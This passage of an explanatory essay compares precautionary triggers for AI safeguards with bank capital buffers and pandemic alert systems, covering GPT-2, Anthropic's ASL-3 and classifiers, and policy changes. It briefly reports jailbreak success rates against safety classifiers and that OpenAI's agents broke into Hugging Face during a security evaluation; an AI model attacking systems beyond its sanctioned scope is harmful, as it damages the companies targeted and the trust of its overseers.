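The method avoids probabilities, but its result depends heavily on which scenarios are included. If we add a fourth scenario with growth of 28 points a year and the same jump, the largest regret rises to 7.3 for the trigger at 159 and to 5.1 for the one at 154, so 154 becomes the best of the three. It is the best even if everyone considers the new scenario very unlikely. The table also omits scenarios in which the hazard never arrives, and this omission favours early triggers.

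Planners can reduce the influence of a single extreme scenario by choosing the trigger that performs tolerably in the most scenarios. If they can tolerate a regret of up to $4 billion, the triggers at 154 and 159 are each tolerable in three of the four scenarios, while the one at 169 is tolerable in two. Simulating hundreds of scenarios would allow a finer comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that would remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions turned out to be wrong.

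Economists have also looked for rules that limit the worst outcome when a regulator doesn't know what a company will learn. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that such rules need hard quotas. Without them, results can be arbitrarily bad if a company stays just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both through use and through waiting. They propose an "adaptive speed limit", a cap, updated as evidence arrives, on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period. The cap is the level the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. They prove that no other policy gives a better guarantee against the worst case, even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. The regulator also never has a reason to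 abandon the policy halfway.

This is a worst-case guarantee, not minimax regret, and it covers uncertainty about the company, not the technology. To calculate the cap, the regulator still needs an initial probability that the technology is dangerous, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can supply.

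## What early triggers have cost in AI so far

The cost-loss rule assumes that people can tell afterwards which alarms were false. For AI this is rarely possible, because the response itself may have prevented the harm.

A year without an attack is only weak evidence that a model is safe, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model could really help a novice make a biological weapon. If it could, the chance of an attack in any year would be 5 percent without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. After a year with no attack, the chance that the model is dangerous would fall from 10 percent to 9.95 percent if safeguards were in place, and to 9.5 percent if they were not.

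Researchers can get better evidence from a trial in which novices attempt a safe stand-in for the attack, with and without an unprotected copy of the model. If the trial detects a real effect 80 percent of the time and falsely detects one 5 percent of the time, a negative result cuts a 10 percent chance of danger to about 2 percent. They can also study what happened after someone released a similar model without protections, or check the logs of blocked requests for serious attempts at misuse.

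An early alarm can also still be useful. If the next model has the dangerous ability, the company would have needed the safeguards anyway, and starting early only meant having them in place some months before they were needed.

### GPT-2

In early 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and held back the full version for fear of misuse. OpenAI had set no threshold in advance, so this was a judgement rather than a strict trigger. It released a version with 124 million parameters first and larger ones over the following months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that August that it planned to release the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, within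 a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind.

The full model came out that November, about nine months after the announcement. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. This finding covered only the smaller versions, but it suggests that the alarm was false for this model. OpenAI also said that it couldn't know of every threat, and that a determined group could build a copy without waiting for the release. It expected misuse to become more likely as such systems grew more reliable and coherent.

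The main downside was the nine-month wait. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but doubted that the release deserved so much fanfare. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended it as practice. He argued that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them.

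### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic's policy required a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below this threshold but had improved on test tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic decided to apply the safeguards to its next top model whether or not tests showed a need.

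That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on the tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before. Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger, but it hadn't confirmed it either. It launched Opus 4 in May 2025 with the safeguards on and said it might turn them off if further tests showed they weren't needed.

The main safeguard against misuse is a set of *classifiers*, separate models that check users' prompts and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around the protections. It limited how fast data could leave its network to make the model's weights harder to steal.

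Anthropic had been building the deployment safeguards since at least October 2024, seven months before it activated them. The best models gain about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 8 points in seven months. If Anthropic had waited for Opus 4's test results to start work, it would have had to delay the launch by months or release the model without the safeguards.

Anthropic also loosened its rules as the release of Opus 4 approached. Its ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025)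 points out that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out contained no such definition. A company spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy.

Nine months after the launch, it was unclear whether the alarm had been false. Anthropic's models by then passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic to work on the policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. Anthropic called the results of its laboratory research ambiguous and said such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

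OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards, although it said in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised this in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that other developers should copy.

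OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason. By August 2026 it was treating two newer models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*. A precaution for one product had become routine. If the later ratings are right, the first alarm looks early at worst, rather than false.

### Keeping Mythos Preview off the market

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because of the large jump in its capabilities. It offered the model only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work.

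The public waited about two months for a comparable model, equivalent to a little over 2 points of progress on the index. *Behold Mythos!* describes how, in June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with extra safeguards and gave selected partners Claude Mythos 5. The two lines have since performed similarly on ordinary work. According to Anthropic's page on *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent, slightly below Mythos's 75.3 percent, because its safeguards intervened on some tasks. The restriction affects security researchers and biologists more, since they have to pass vetting to use the model's full abilities in their own fields.

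This alarm is supported by more evidence than the biological ones. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, which showed that AI systems of that year could attack real companies. The break-in doesn't prove that criminals would have done serious damage with Mythos Preview, but it makes it less likely that the alarm was false.

### What the safeguards cost to run

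The best figures on overhead are for the classifiers. The first version, which Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, cut the success rate of advanced jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but needed 23.7 percent more computation. Newer figures are in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* and a technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The new system saves computation by screening all traffic with a lightweight probe of the model's internal activity and sending only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

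| | First version | New version, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of real traffic |
| Refusals per million requests | 3,800 more | 500 |

The refusal figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is an increase over the unprotected model. That increase was also too small to be statistically significant. The fall in computation is much clearer, and it didn't obviously weaken the protection. In 1,700 hours of attacks on the new system, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

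Cheaper safeguards justify earlier triggers. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computation for its users. The first version of the safeguards would cost it $2.4 billion a year, and the new version would cost $100 million. If the safeguards would avert a loss of $21 billion, as in the earlier example, the lowest probability of harm that justifies a year of protection falls from about 11 percent to about 0.5 percent.

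A refusal rate doesn't measure how much harm each refusal does. Five hundred refusals per million may hardly matter if they block idle questions, but they matter more if they mostly block vaccine researchers. Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions, which reduces this harm but adds paperwork.

Staff time is harder to measure. Karnofsky says engineers, product teams and outside partners all had to change their work to accommodate the classifiers, and he is unsure whether the result was worth so much effort. He also worries that the focus on stolen weights drew people away from routine security.

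Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced in November 2026, gives a better idea of the scale. The delay was worth about 1.6 points on the index. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

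Investors seemed untroubled, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, but one morning's price is weak evidence about the cost of a delay. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, so it is evidence about the cost of a pause but not about what a trigger can make a company do.

### From halts to roadmaps

Before 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that language. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections, from stricter measures Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. It also introduced the regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic calls non-binding.

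Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed the thresholds, so it had only a weak case for action by other companies or governments. The political climate had turned against regulation. The higher safety levels required protections that one company might be unable to build alone. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, the report's top standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

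Karnofsky thought models might well reach the higher thresholds within two years, and that meeting the requirements by then could mean pausing for years while rivals carried on. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, because in his experience those get people to act.

Critics disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI argue that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They add that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic will largely grade its own work. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, since an escape clause let it relax its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. In *Anthropic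 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he would rather it say so now than break them silently later.

A trigger needs a stated response, and the change made that response much less certain. Version 3.0 keeps the threshold for automated AI research. If a model reaches it, Anthropic is committed to pursuing the relevant roadmap goals, but it can revise those goals.

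Anthropic has met some of the goals. By April it had launched research projects on unconventional ways to secure its systems. In October it finished an automated method for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

### Have the alarms worn out the rules?

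Karnofsky's account is evidence that a trigger can distort the tests used to judge whether it has been reached. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy at the time would have required a costly slowdown or pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. His account is first-hand, but he isn't neutral, because he had pushed for the new policy for about a year.

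That pressure came from the burden of the response, not from repeated false alarms. The evidence for the ASL-3 alarm was weak, but the safeguards were manageable and Anthropic kept them. No model had officially triggered the commitment to halt when Anthropic abandoned it.

There is much less evidence that people have stopped listening to warnings. Karnofsky predicts that if one company slowed down on uncertain evidence, others would mostly see it as "crying wolf", but the six-week delay in November is too short and too recent to test this. InfoQ (2026) reports that Reddit commenters brought up GPT-2 when they asked whether the warnings about Mythos were hype. The thread doesn't show that the GPT-2 alarm made policymakers or customers less willing to act on the new one. Williams and Freund do report a loss of trust in Anthropic, which they attribute to the company breaking what had seemed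 to be a binding promise.

A proper test of whether repeated warnings cause fatigue would compare how governments, customers and rival companies reacted to successive warnings of similar strength. The few reactions on record don't suggest fatigue. OpenAI took its own precautionary step two months after Anthropic's, and some companies have adopted similar classifiers. Governments have moved slowly, which Anthropic attributes to a political climate that favours competitiveness and economic growth.

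## The countercyclical capital buffer and its year of notice

AI companies have used capability triggers for only about three years, too short a time to show how often the triggers fire early enough. Bank regulators have an older trigger, the *countercyclical capital buffer*. They require banks to hold extra capital when credit grows unusually fast, give them up to a year to comply, and let them use that capital when losses come. Economists have checked the buffer's main indicator against dozens of banking crises.

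### Capital for bad years

Suppose a bank has lent £100 billion, of which £92 billion came from depositors and other lenders and £8 billion from its shareholders. The shareholders' £8 billion is the bank's capital, which the bank has lent out like the rest rather than kept as cash. If borrowers fail to repay £5 billion, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors are safe, but only £3 billion of capital is left. The bank will probably lend less until its capital recovers. When many banks do this at once, even healthy businesses can't borrow, and the recession gets worse.

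The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors that sets international standards, introduced the buffer in 2010, after the global financial crisis. The buffer's main purpose is to keep banks lending through the next crisis. It may also slow a credit boom by making credit more expensive, but the committee treats that as a side benefit. The buffer is therefore more like an AI safeguard than a pause in AI development.

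The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) starts with the ratio of private credit (what households and businesses owe) to GDP. This ratio tends to rise over the decades, so the guidance compares it with its own long-run trend. The difference, in percentage points, is the *credit-to-GDP gap*. If the gap G is between 2 and 10 points, the suggested buffer is

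B = 2.5 × (G − 2) / 8

as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total of the bank's loans and investments in which riskier ones count for more. Below 2 points the buffer is zero, and above 10 it stays at 2.5 percent. A gap of 6 points gives 1.25 percent, or £1.25 billion for a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets.

### Slow to rise, quick to fall

Regulators announce an increase in the buffer up to 12 months before it takes effect, but a cut takes effect at once. Banks need notice of an increase because they raise capital by keeping profits or selling new shares, and both take time. A bank that had to comply overnight might have to cut its lending instead, which would cause the shortage of credit that the buffer is meant to prevent. Cuts are immediate because banks in a crisis need to absorb losses right away, and a requirement that stayed in force for another year would discourage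 them from using their capital to do so.

When the committee chose the thresholds, it wanted the gap to pass 2 points at least two to three years before a crisis, because banks get a year to raise capital.

British figures in the guidance show how much the length of notice affects the buffer. Suppose regulators had followed the guide before Britain's crisis began in the third quarter of 2007, taking one quarter to act on each reading and then giving banks a year's notice. The buffer in force when the crisis began would have reflected the gap in the second quarter of 2006, which was 9.7 points, so banks would have held an extra 2.4 percent. With two years' notice, it would have reflected an earlier gap of 2.7 points, and banks would have held only an extra 0.2 percent.

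A single trigger at 10 points would have been late. The gap reached 10 in the third quarter of 2006, so with one year's notice the requirement would have taken effect one quarter after the crisis began. The sliding scale avoids this because banks start building capital while the signal is still weak.

Even a timely buffer could have been too small. According to the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024), the Bank of England estimates that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 percent in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. The guide's recommendations stop at 2.5 percent, although national regulators may set a higher buffer.

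The gap is also a poor signal for releasing the buffer. In Britain it kept rising after the crisis began, to almost 24 points in early 2009, because GDP fell while credit did not. A regulator who followed the guide mechanically would have kept the buffer at its maximum just when banks needed to use it.

### How well the gap warns

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, compared the gap with other possible indicators, including GDP growth, share prices and bank profits. Their paper, *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011), found that the gap gave the best early warning, often starting to rise three or four years before a crisis. The table shows how the gap performed for 36 crises at different thresholds, and the buffer that the Basel guide would suggest at each.

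| Gap above | Suggested buffer | Crises with a signal in the three years before | Other quarters with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0% | 89% | 38% |
| 4 points | 0.6% | 83% | 29% |
| 6 points | 1.25% | 75% | 21% |
| 8 points | 1.9% | 69% | 16% |
| 10 points | 2.5% | 67% | 11% |

Because crises are rare, at most about half of the time that the gap spends above 10 points is a real warning. In this sample, crises came about once every 20 to 25 years. A country with one crisis every 22 years spends three of those years in the run-up and about 17 in calm, leaving out the two years after the crisis begins, as the study does. With false alarms in 11 percent of quarters, the gap would be above 10 points for about 1.9 of the calm years and, at best, 2 of the run-up years. For a threshold of 2 points, less than a third of the time above it is a real warning.

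The sliding scale makes the false signals more tolerable. Nearly half of them came with a gap between 2 and 6 points, when the guide asks for less than half of the maximum buffer, and fewer than a third came with a gap above 10. The study also counts any signal more than three years before a crisis as false, so some of the false signals were only early. Others came before serious trouble that never became a full crisis, as in Germany in the late 1990s.

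The misses are harder to excuse. In the year before the 2007 crisis, Germany's gap averaged 11 points below trend, because German banks were losing money mainly on loans abroad. Drehmann and colleagues got a better warning by weighting each country's gap by how much the banks had lent there. An AI regulator who measured only domestic developers could make the same mistake.

These success rates probably overstate how well the guide would work for future crises, because the Basel Committee chose its thresholds of 2 and 10 after looking at many of the crises used to test it.

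### A trend that later data redraw

The main criticism is that nobody knows the trend at the time. Statisticians estimate it by drawing a smooth line through past data, and the end of the line is the least certain part because later data can change it. *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) compared the gaps that American regulators would have calculated between 1980 and 2010 with those later calculated from the full data. The revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves, and they came almost entirely from changes in the estimated trend rather than from changes to the credit and GDP figures.

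Edge and Meisenzahl then supposed that regulators would act whenever the gap was in the highest tenth of the values seen so far. With the Basel Committee's method, only 40 percent of the quarters that looked this high at the time still did with hindsight. But regulators would have missed just 9 percent of the quarters that really were high.

One false alarm came in late 2001, near the bottom of an American recession. Edge and Meisenzahl estimate that a 2 percent buffer would have reduced lending by $45 billion to $141 billion. At the upper end, inflation-adjusted bank lending would have shrunk over the following year instead of staying flat. They accept that sensible regulators might not have raised the buffer in a recession, and they don't estimate how much the buffer would save in a real crisis.

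A year's notice gives regulators some chance to catch such errors. With one more year of data, 38 percent of the quarters that had seemed high no longer did. Since cuts take effect immediately, a regulator could cancel an increase before banks had to meet it, though some banks would already have started raising capital.

Drehmann and colleagues call the criticism misleading, because regulators need the gap to warn of crises, even if it doesn't match later estimates of the trend. They recalculated the gap with full hindsight and found that it predicted crises only slightly better. At the best threshold, it caught 72 percent of crises and gave false signals in 12 percent of other quarters. The gap that regulators could have calculated at the time caught 67 percent and gave false signals in 11 percent. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a later defence of the indicator,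 concedes that many criticisms have merit but says some misread its role.

The reply is convincing on the choice of indicator. But a false alarm like the one in 2001 would still be costly, which is a good reason to let officials overrule the guide.

### A guide that officials must answer to

An automatic trigger would make the buffer follow the formula. Its great advantage is that it would work even during a boom, when banks are profitable, borrowers are happy and few politicians want to tighten credit. Everyone could also anticipate changes in the buffer. But every indicator that Drehmann and colleagues tested gave false signals, and a fall in GDP widens the credit-to-GDP gap just as a credit boom does, so the formula could raise the buffer when there is no boom.

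A fully discretionary trigger lets officials use everything they know, including surveys, house prices and conversations with banks, but they may also keep finding reasons to wait.

The Basel rules fall between the two. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), the current version of the guidance, requires national authorities to calculate the gap and publish it regularly. They should also review the evidence at least every quarter and explain how they used it. But the gap "does not need to play a dominant role" in the decision. The public can therefore see when officials don't act, but officials can comply indefinitely by publishing plausible reasons for not acting.

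An AI version could work the same way. Suppose an agency published the growth of the Epoch Capabilities Index every quarter, and a guide for how much of their computing power leading companies should devote to safety testing. The guide might start at zero for growth of 14 points a year and rise to 5 percent at 28. At 21 points a year, the guide would be 2.5 percent, and if the agency chose less, it would have to explain why in public. Google's safety framework, by contrast, has no reference pace.

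### Nothing to release in 2020

Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020), who reviewed the rules in 33 countries, note that many released their buffers during the Covid-19 crisis, the first time that countries had used the tool widely in a downturn. Many others, including the United States, had nothing to release because their rate was still zero. The credit gap could not have predicted the crisis, because the crisis didn't begin with credit.

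The Bank of England had a buffer to release after the Brexit referendum in 2016 and again in 2020. It could not have built either buffer in time if it had waited for a signal.

Since then, more countries have adopted a *positive neutral rate*, a buffer rate kept above zero even when risks look normal. By November 2024, at least 17 jurisdictions had such a policy or were preparing one, according to the Basel Committee. The table gives some of their target rates and the dates planned at that time.

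| Jurisdiction | Target rate in normal times | From |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2% | July 2023 |
| Sweden | 2% | June 2023 |
| Netherlands | 2% | May 2024 |
| Ireland | 1.5% | June 2024 |
| Australia | 1% | January 2023 |
| Spain | 1% | October 2026 |
| Greece | 0.5% | October 2026 |

Regulators gave several reasons for a standing buffer. It covers shocks that no indicator tracks and errors in measuring the risks that indicators do track. The Basel Committee's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* adds that banks may be reluctant to use their buffers under stress unless a regulator explicitly releases them. The Dutch central bank based its rate mainly on banks' losses in earlier crises, a method that doesn't require forecasting the next one.

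Requiring a buffer in normal times costs banks money every year, even when nothing goes wrong. In return, regulators have less to do when a signal comes. A country that already requires 2 percent needs to add only half a point to reach 2.5, and if the signal never comes, its banks still have most of the protection.

### What carries over to AI

The standing buffer probably offers the most useful lesson. Some AI protections, such as basic security for model weights, could apply to every leading model whether or not a trigger has fired. Anthropic and OpenAI already do something similar with their biological safeguards. When a trigger fired, developers would then only have to add the missing protections, which takes less time.

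The timing rule also applies to AI policy. The Basel Committee asked for a warning two to three times as long as the notice banks needed. The extra time allows for slow data, hesitant officials and a gradual build-up. By that standard, a safeguard that takes a year to build needs an indicator that gives two to three years' warning. At the recent pace, the index would rise 28 to 42 points in that time.

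Raising protections slowly and releasing them quickly makes less sense for AI. Banks hold capital to use it up in a crisis, so regulators release the buffer when harm arrives. If someone misuses a model to attack hospitals, its developer should tighten access instead. The banking rule is based on the principle of acting fastest where delay does the most harm, which for AI usually means tightening as fast as the work allows. A quick release is still valuable after a false alarm, since people will accept an early trigger more easily if they trust officials to switch it off.

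### A surge index for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Pranav Mehta, July 2026) proposes a system modelled on these banking rules. It focuses on models that companies use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell and face fewer rules. A government coordinator would collect reports from the companies and set requirements for the whole sector. When progress sped up, companies would have to do more testing and accept more outside audits, and they might have to isolate models from networks or deploy them more slowly.

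The counterpart of the credit gap is a *Capability Surge Index*. It tracks how fast a measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk is growing across the most important companies. For each model,

ECAR = C × A × R

where C is effective training compute, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. Two faster signals supplement the index: whether models have crossed thresholds on tests of dangerous abilities, and how quickly scores are rising on tests of AI agents. As in banking, the coordinator would have to respond to the index publicly but could choose a different requirement.

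The formula shares a weakness with the credit gap. Mehta measures autonomy and reach against the most autonomous and most widely used systems so far, so the baseline rises as the field advances. Suppose the leading models double their effective compute and learn to work unsupervised for ten times as long. The most autonomous model still has an A of 1, and if its reach is unchanged, its ECAR only doubles. The tests of AI agents might reveal the gain in autonomy, but the main index would miss it. A fixed-year baseline, like the one OpenAI used for the pace of progress, would avoid the problem.

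Like banks estimating their own risks, companies would also have a reason to understate their numbers. Basel limits this with a floor, so a bank's own models can't bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives. Mehta similarly suggests standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, with each company publishing both its own figure and the standard one.

Mehta acknowledges where the analogy fails. Auditors can check a bank's books because assets and liabilities must balance, but no such accounts exist for AI capability. Markets constantly price banks' risk, and nothing comparable exists for AI developers. The lack of a market signal may matter less for early warning than it seems, since Drehmann and colleagues found that market measures of bank risk stayed low and stable before the 2007 crisis. A more serious difference is that a central bank can lend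 to the whole financial system if capital buffers fail, but nobody could do the equivalent for a dangerous AI system that had spread.

The difference in speed is the hardest to design around. Credit booms last for years, whereas Mehta puts AI capability cycles at weeks to quarters. Suppose progress doubles from 14 points a year to 28 for six months, and the index detects this after three months. With a year's notice, the new requirements take effect in month 15, nine months after the surge ends. By then, the best score has risen 17.5 points since detection.

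Mehta therefore bases the index on a window of weeks to a few quarters, and lets a dangerous test result tighten the rules immediately. That solves the delay in deciding, but companies still need time to comply. If a surge gives six months' warning, Basel's proportions leave two or three months' notice. A company can restrict a model's tools or book extra testers in that time, but it would struggle to build new safeguards. Anthropic worked on its biological safeguards for at least seven months. Companies would need to have such slow protections in place already, or start on them at a much earlier signal than a surge.

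Mehta also proposes relaxing the rules in calm periods, arguing that a system which visibly loosens is more likely to survive changes of government. Slower growth justifies a smaller safety buffer, but models keep their abilities when progress slows, unlike credit, which can shrink after a boom. Protections against what models can already do would therefore have to stay.

The Basel Committee could set its thresholds by looking at dozens of crises, but there has been no AI catastrophe to show which values of the surge index are dangerous. Mehta acknowledges that ratios and tiers could give a false impression of rigour, and would test the measures in exercises before anyone relied on them. Participation would be voluntary at first, because the American agencies he has in mind can't compel companies to report.

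## Pandemic and natural-hazard alerts

The US National Weather Service issues thousands of tornado warnings a year and checks them against what happened, whereas a bank regulator may see few alarms in a career because a country can go twenty years between banking crises. Records for epidemic, earthquake and flood alerts are less complete, but researchers have estimated how often these alerts fail and the consequences when they do. In several of these fields, the best trigger is well below the level that causes damage.

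### When to lock down a city

Hospital admissions keep rising after epidemic restrictions begin, because people who catch a virus the day before a lockdown may not reach hospital for another week or two. *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand*, a model of Covid-19 around Austin, Texas, projected that acting two weeks late would make demand for care peak four weeks earlier and leave too few intensive-care beds. Austin ordered its residents to stay at home on 24 March 2020.

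Texas made the city relax that order on 1 May, and local leaders wanted to know when to lock down again. In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) looked for the trigger that would keep hospitals from overfilling with the fewest days of lockdown. They used new Covid-19 hospital admissions, averaged over seven days, because confirmed cases depend on how many people get tested and deaths come weeks after infection.

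The area had about 3,240 beds for Covid-19 patients. The best policy was to lock down when admissions passed 80 a day, or 215 a day after September 2020. If patients stay ten days on average (an illustrative figure), 80 admissions a day fill 800 beds, a quarter of the total. The first trigger has to leave this much room because hospital numbers keep rising after a lockdown begins. In the simulation, the city locked down in mid-June and hospital numbers didn't peak until late July. The later trigger could be higher because by then many people would have had the disease, and the next wave would subside without a lockdown.

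| Policy from May 2020 | Days of lockdown by September 2021 | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent lockdown | 555 | no second wave |
| Lock down above 50 admissions a day | more than 285 | within capacity |
| Lock down above 80, later 215 | 135 | within capacity |
| No further lockdown | 38 | 80% over capacity |

Setting the trigger at 50 would therefore have added about five months of lockdown and brought almost no benefit by the policy's own standard. But Duque and colleagues defined the hazard narrowly, as overfull hospitals, and their best policy still led to about 2,900 deaths, compared with 81 under permanent lockdown. The best trigger also depended on how well the city shielded vulnerable people. If shielding cut their risk of infection by 80 percent instead of 95, the two thresholds fell to 30 and 110, and the city spent almost a year in lockdown.

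### Four stages instead of two

In May 2020 Austin adopted a system with four stages, from blue (avoid large gatherings) through yellow and orange to red (stay at home). Yang, Sürer and colleagues set its thresholds by assuming that a day in each stage costs ten times as much as a day in the stage below, and by requiring at least a 95 percent chance that intensive-care beds would not run out (*Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, 2021). By October 2020 the best thresholds were 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red.

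They then ran other systems through the same simulation of Austin, including one based on French rules and one proposed by the Harvard Global Health Institute.

| System and indicator | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds | Median days in the strictest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, hospital admissions | 2.7% | 14 |
| Two stages, hospital admissions | 1.7% | 65 |
| French rules, share of intensive-care beds in use | 38% | 39 |
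| Harvard rules, new cases | 0% | 42 |

Adding the middle stages cut the expected lockdown from nine weeks to two with almost no loss of safety, because milder restrictions had already slowed the epidemic before it reached the red threshold. The French rules did worse than the four-stage system on both safety and lockdown length. They relied on intensive-care occupancy, which rises late in a surge, so the city locked down too late and had to stay locked down longer. A better indicator can therefore reduce both misses and unnecessary restrictions, whereas moving the threshold on a poor one reduces one only by increasing the other.

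The comparison is somewhat biased toward the four-stage system. Yang and colleagues tuned and tested it on separate sets of simulations, but both sets came from the same model, and nobody had tuned the French or Harvard rules for Austin.

The following winter tested the system. In October the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Fewer patients would now overwhelm the hospitals, so the city's advisers lowered the orange and red triggers. Officials kept the change quiet until admissions began to rise, because they feared that shifting thresholds would undermine public trust. The city went to red on 23 December, and the number of intensive-care patients peaked at just under 200 on 12 January.

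So the trigger came just early enough. The red stage also lasted 48 days, although the October simulations had projected 0 to 16. Those simulations assumed 331 beds, which explains at least part of the gap. By late March the county around Austin had recorded 73 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people, against 161 for Texas as a whole. The difference is encouraging, but it can't be credited to the triggers alone, since residents of Texan counties differ in age, wealth and willingness to follow rules.

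Triggers that cover many countries at once are harder to time. *WHO Global Situational Alert System* compared the World Health Organization's Covid-19 alert levels with hospital records. In most of the countries checked, the alert came before the peak in hospital patients. But Luxembourg joined the watchlist only when its hospital numbers were near their peak, and the alert levels for Cyprus and Finland fell while their first peaks were still building.

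### The World Health Organization, too early and too late

In 2009 the WHO's scale for influenza pandemics had six phases, based on how widely a new virus was spreading and not on how ill it made people. The WHO moved to phase 6, a full pandemic, on 11 June 2009, about seven weeks after it had declared an international emergency over swine flu. Some governments had signed contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when the WHO declared phase 6. Most cases turned out to be mild, several countries had vaccine they didn't need, and the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of causing unjustified alarm.

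The trigger detected what it was meant to detect, a virus spreading between continents. But governments had tied it to a response suited to a severe pandemic, and it did not measure severity. Using a general capability score to trigger safeguards against biological weapons would have the same fault.

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa brought the opposite failure, a late alarm. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000. The delay followed the criticism of 2009, but that sequence doesn't establish that the criticism caused it. Another possible reason is that the WHO had only one formal alarm, with no intermediate level. Declaring an emergency can damage a country's trade and travel, so officials had grounds to hold back while the evidence was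 mixed.

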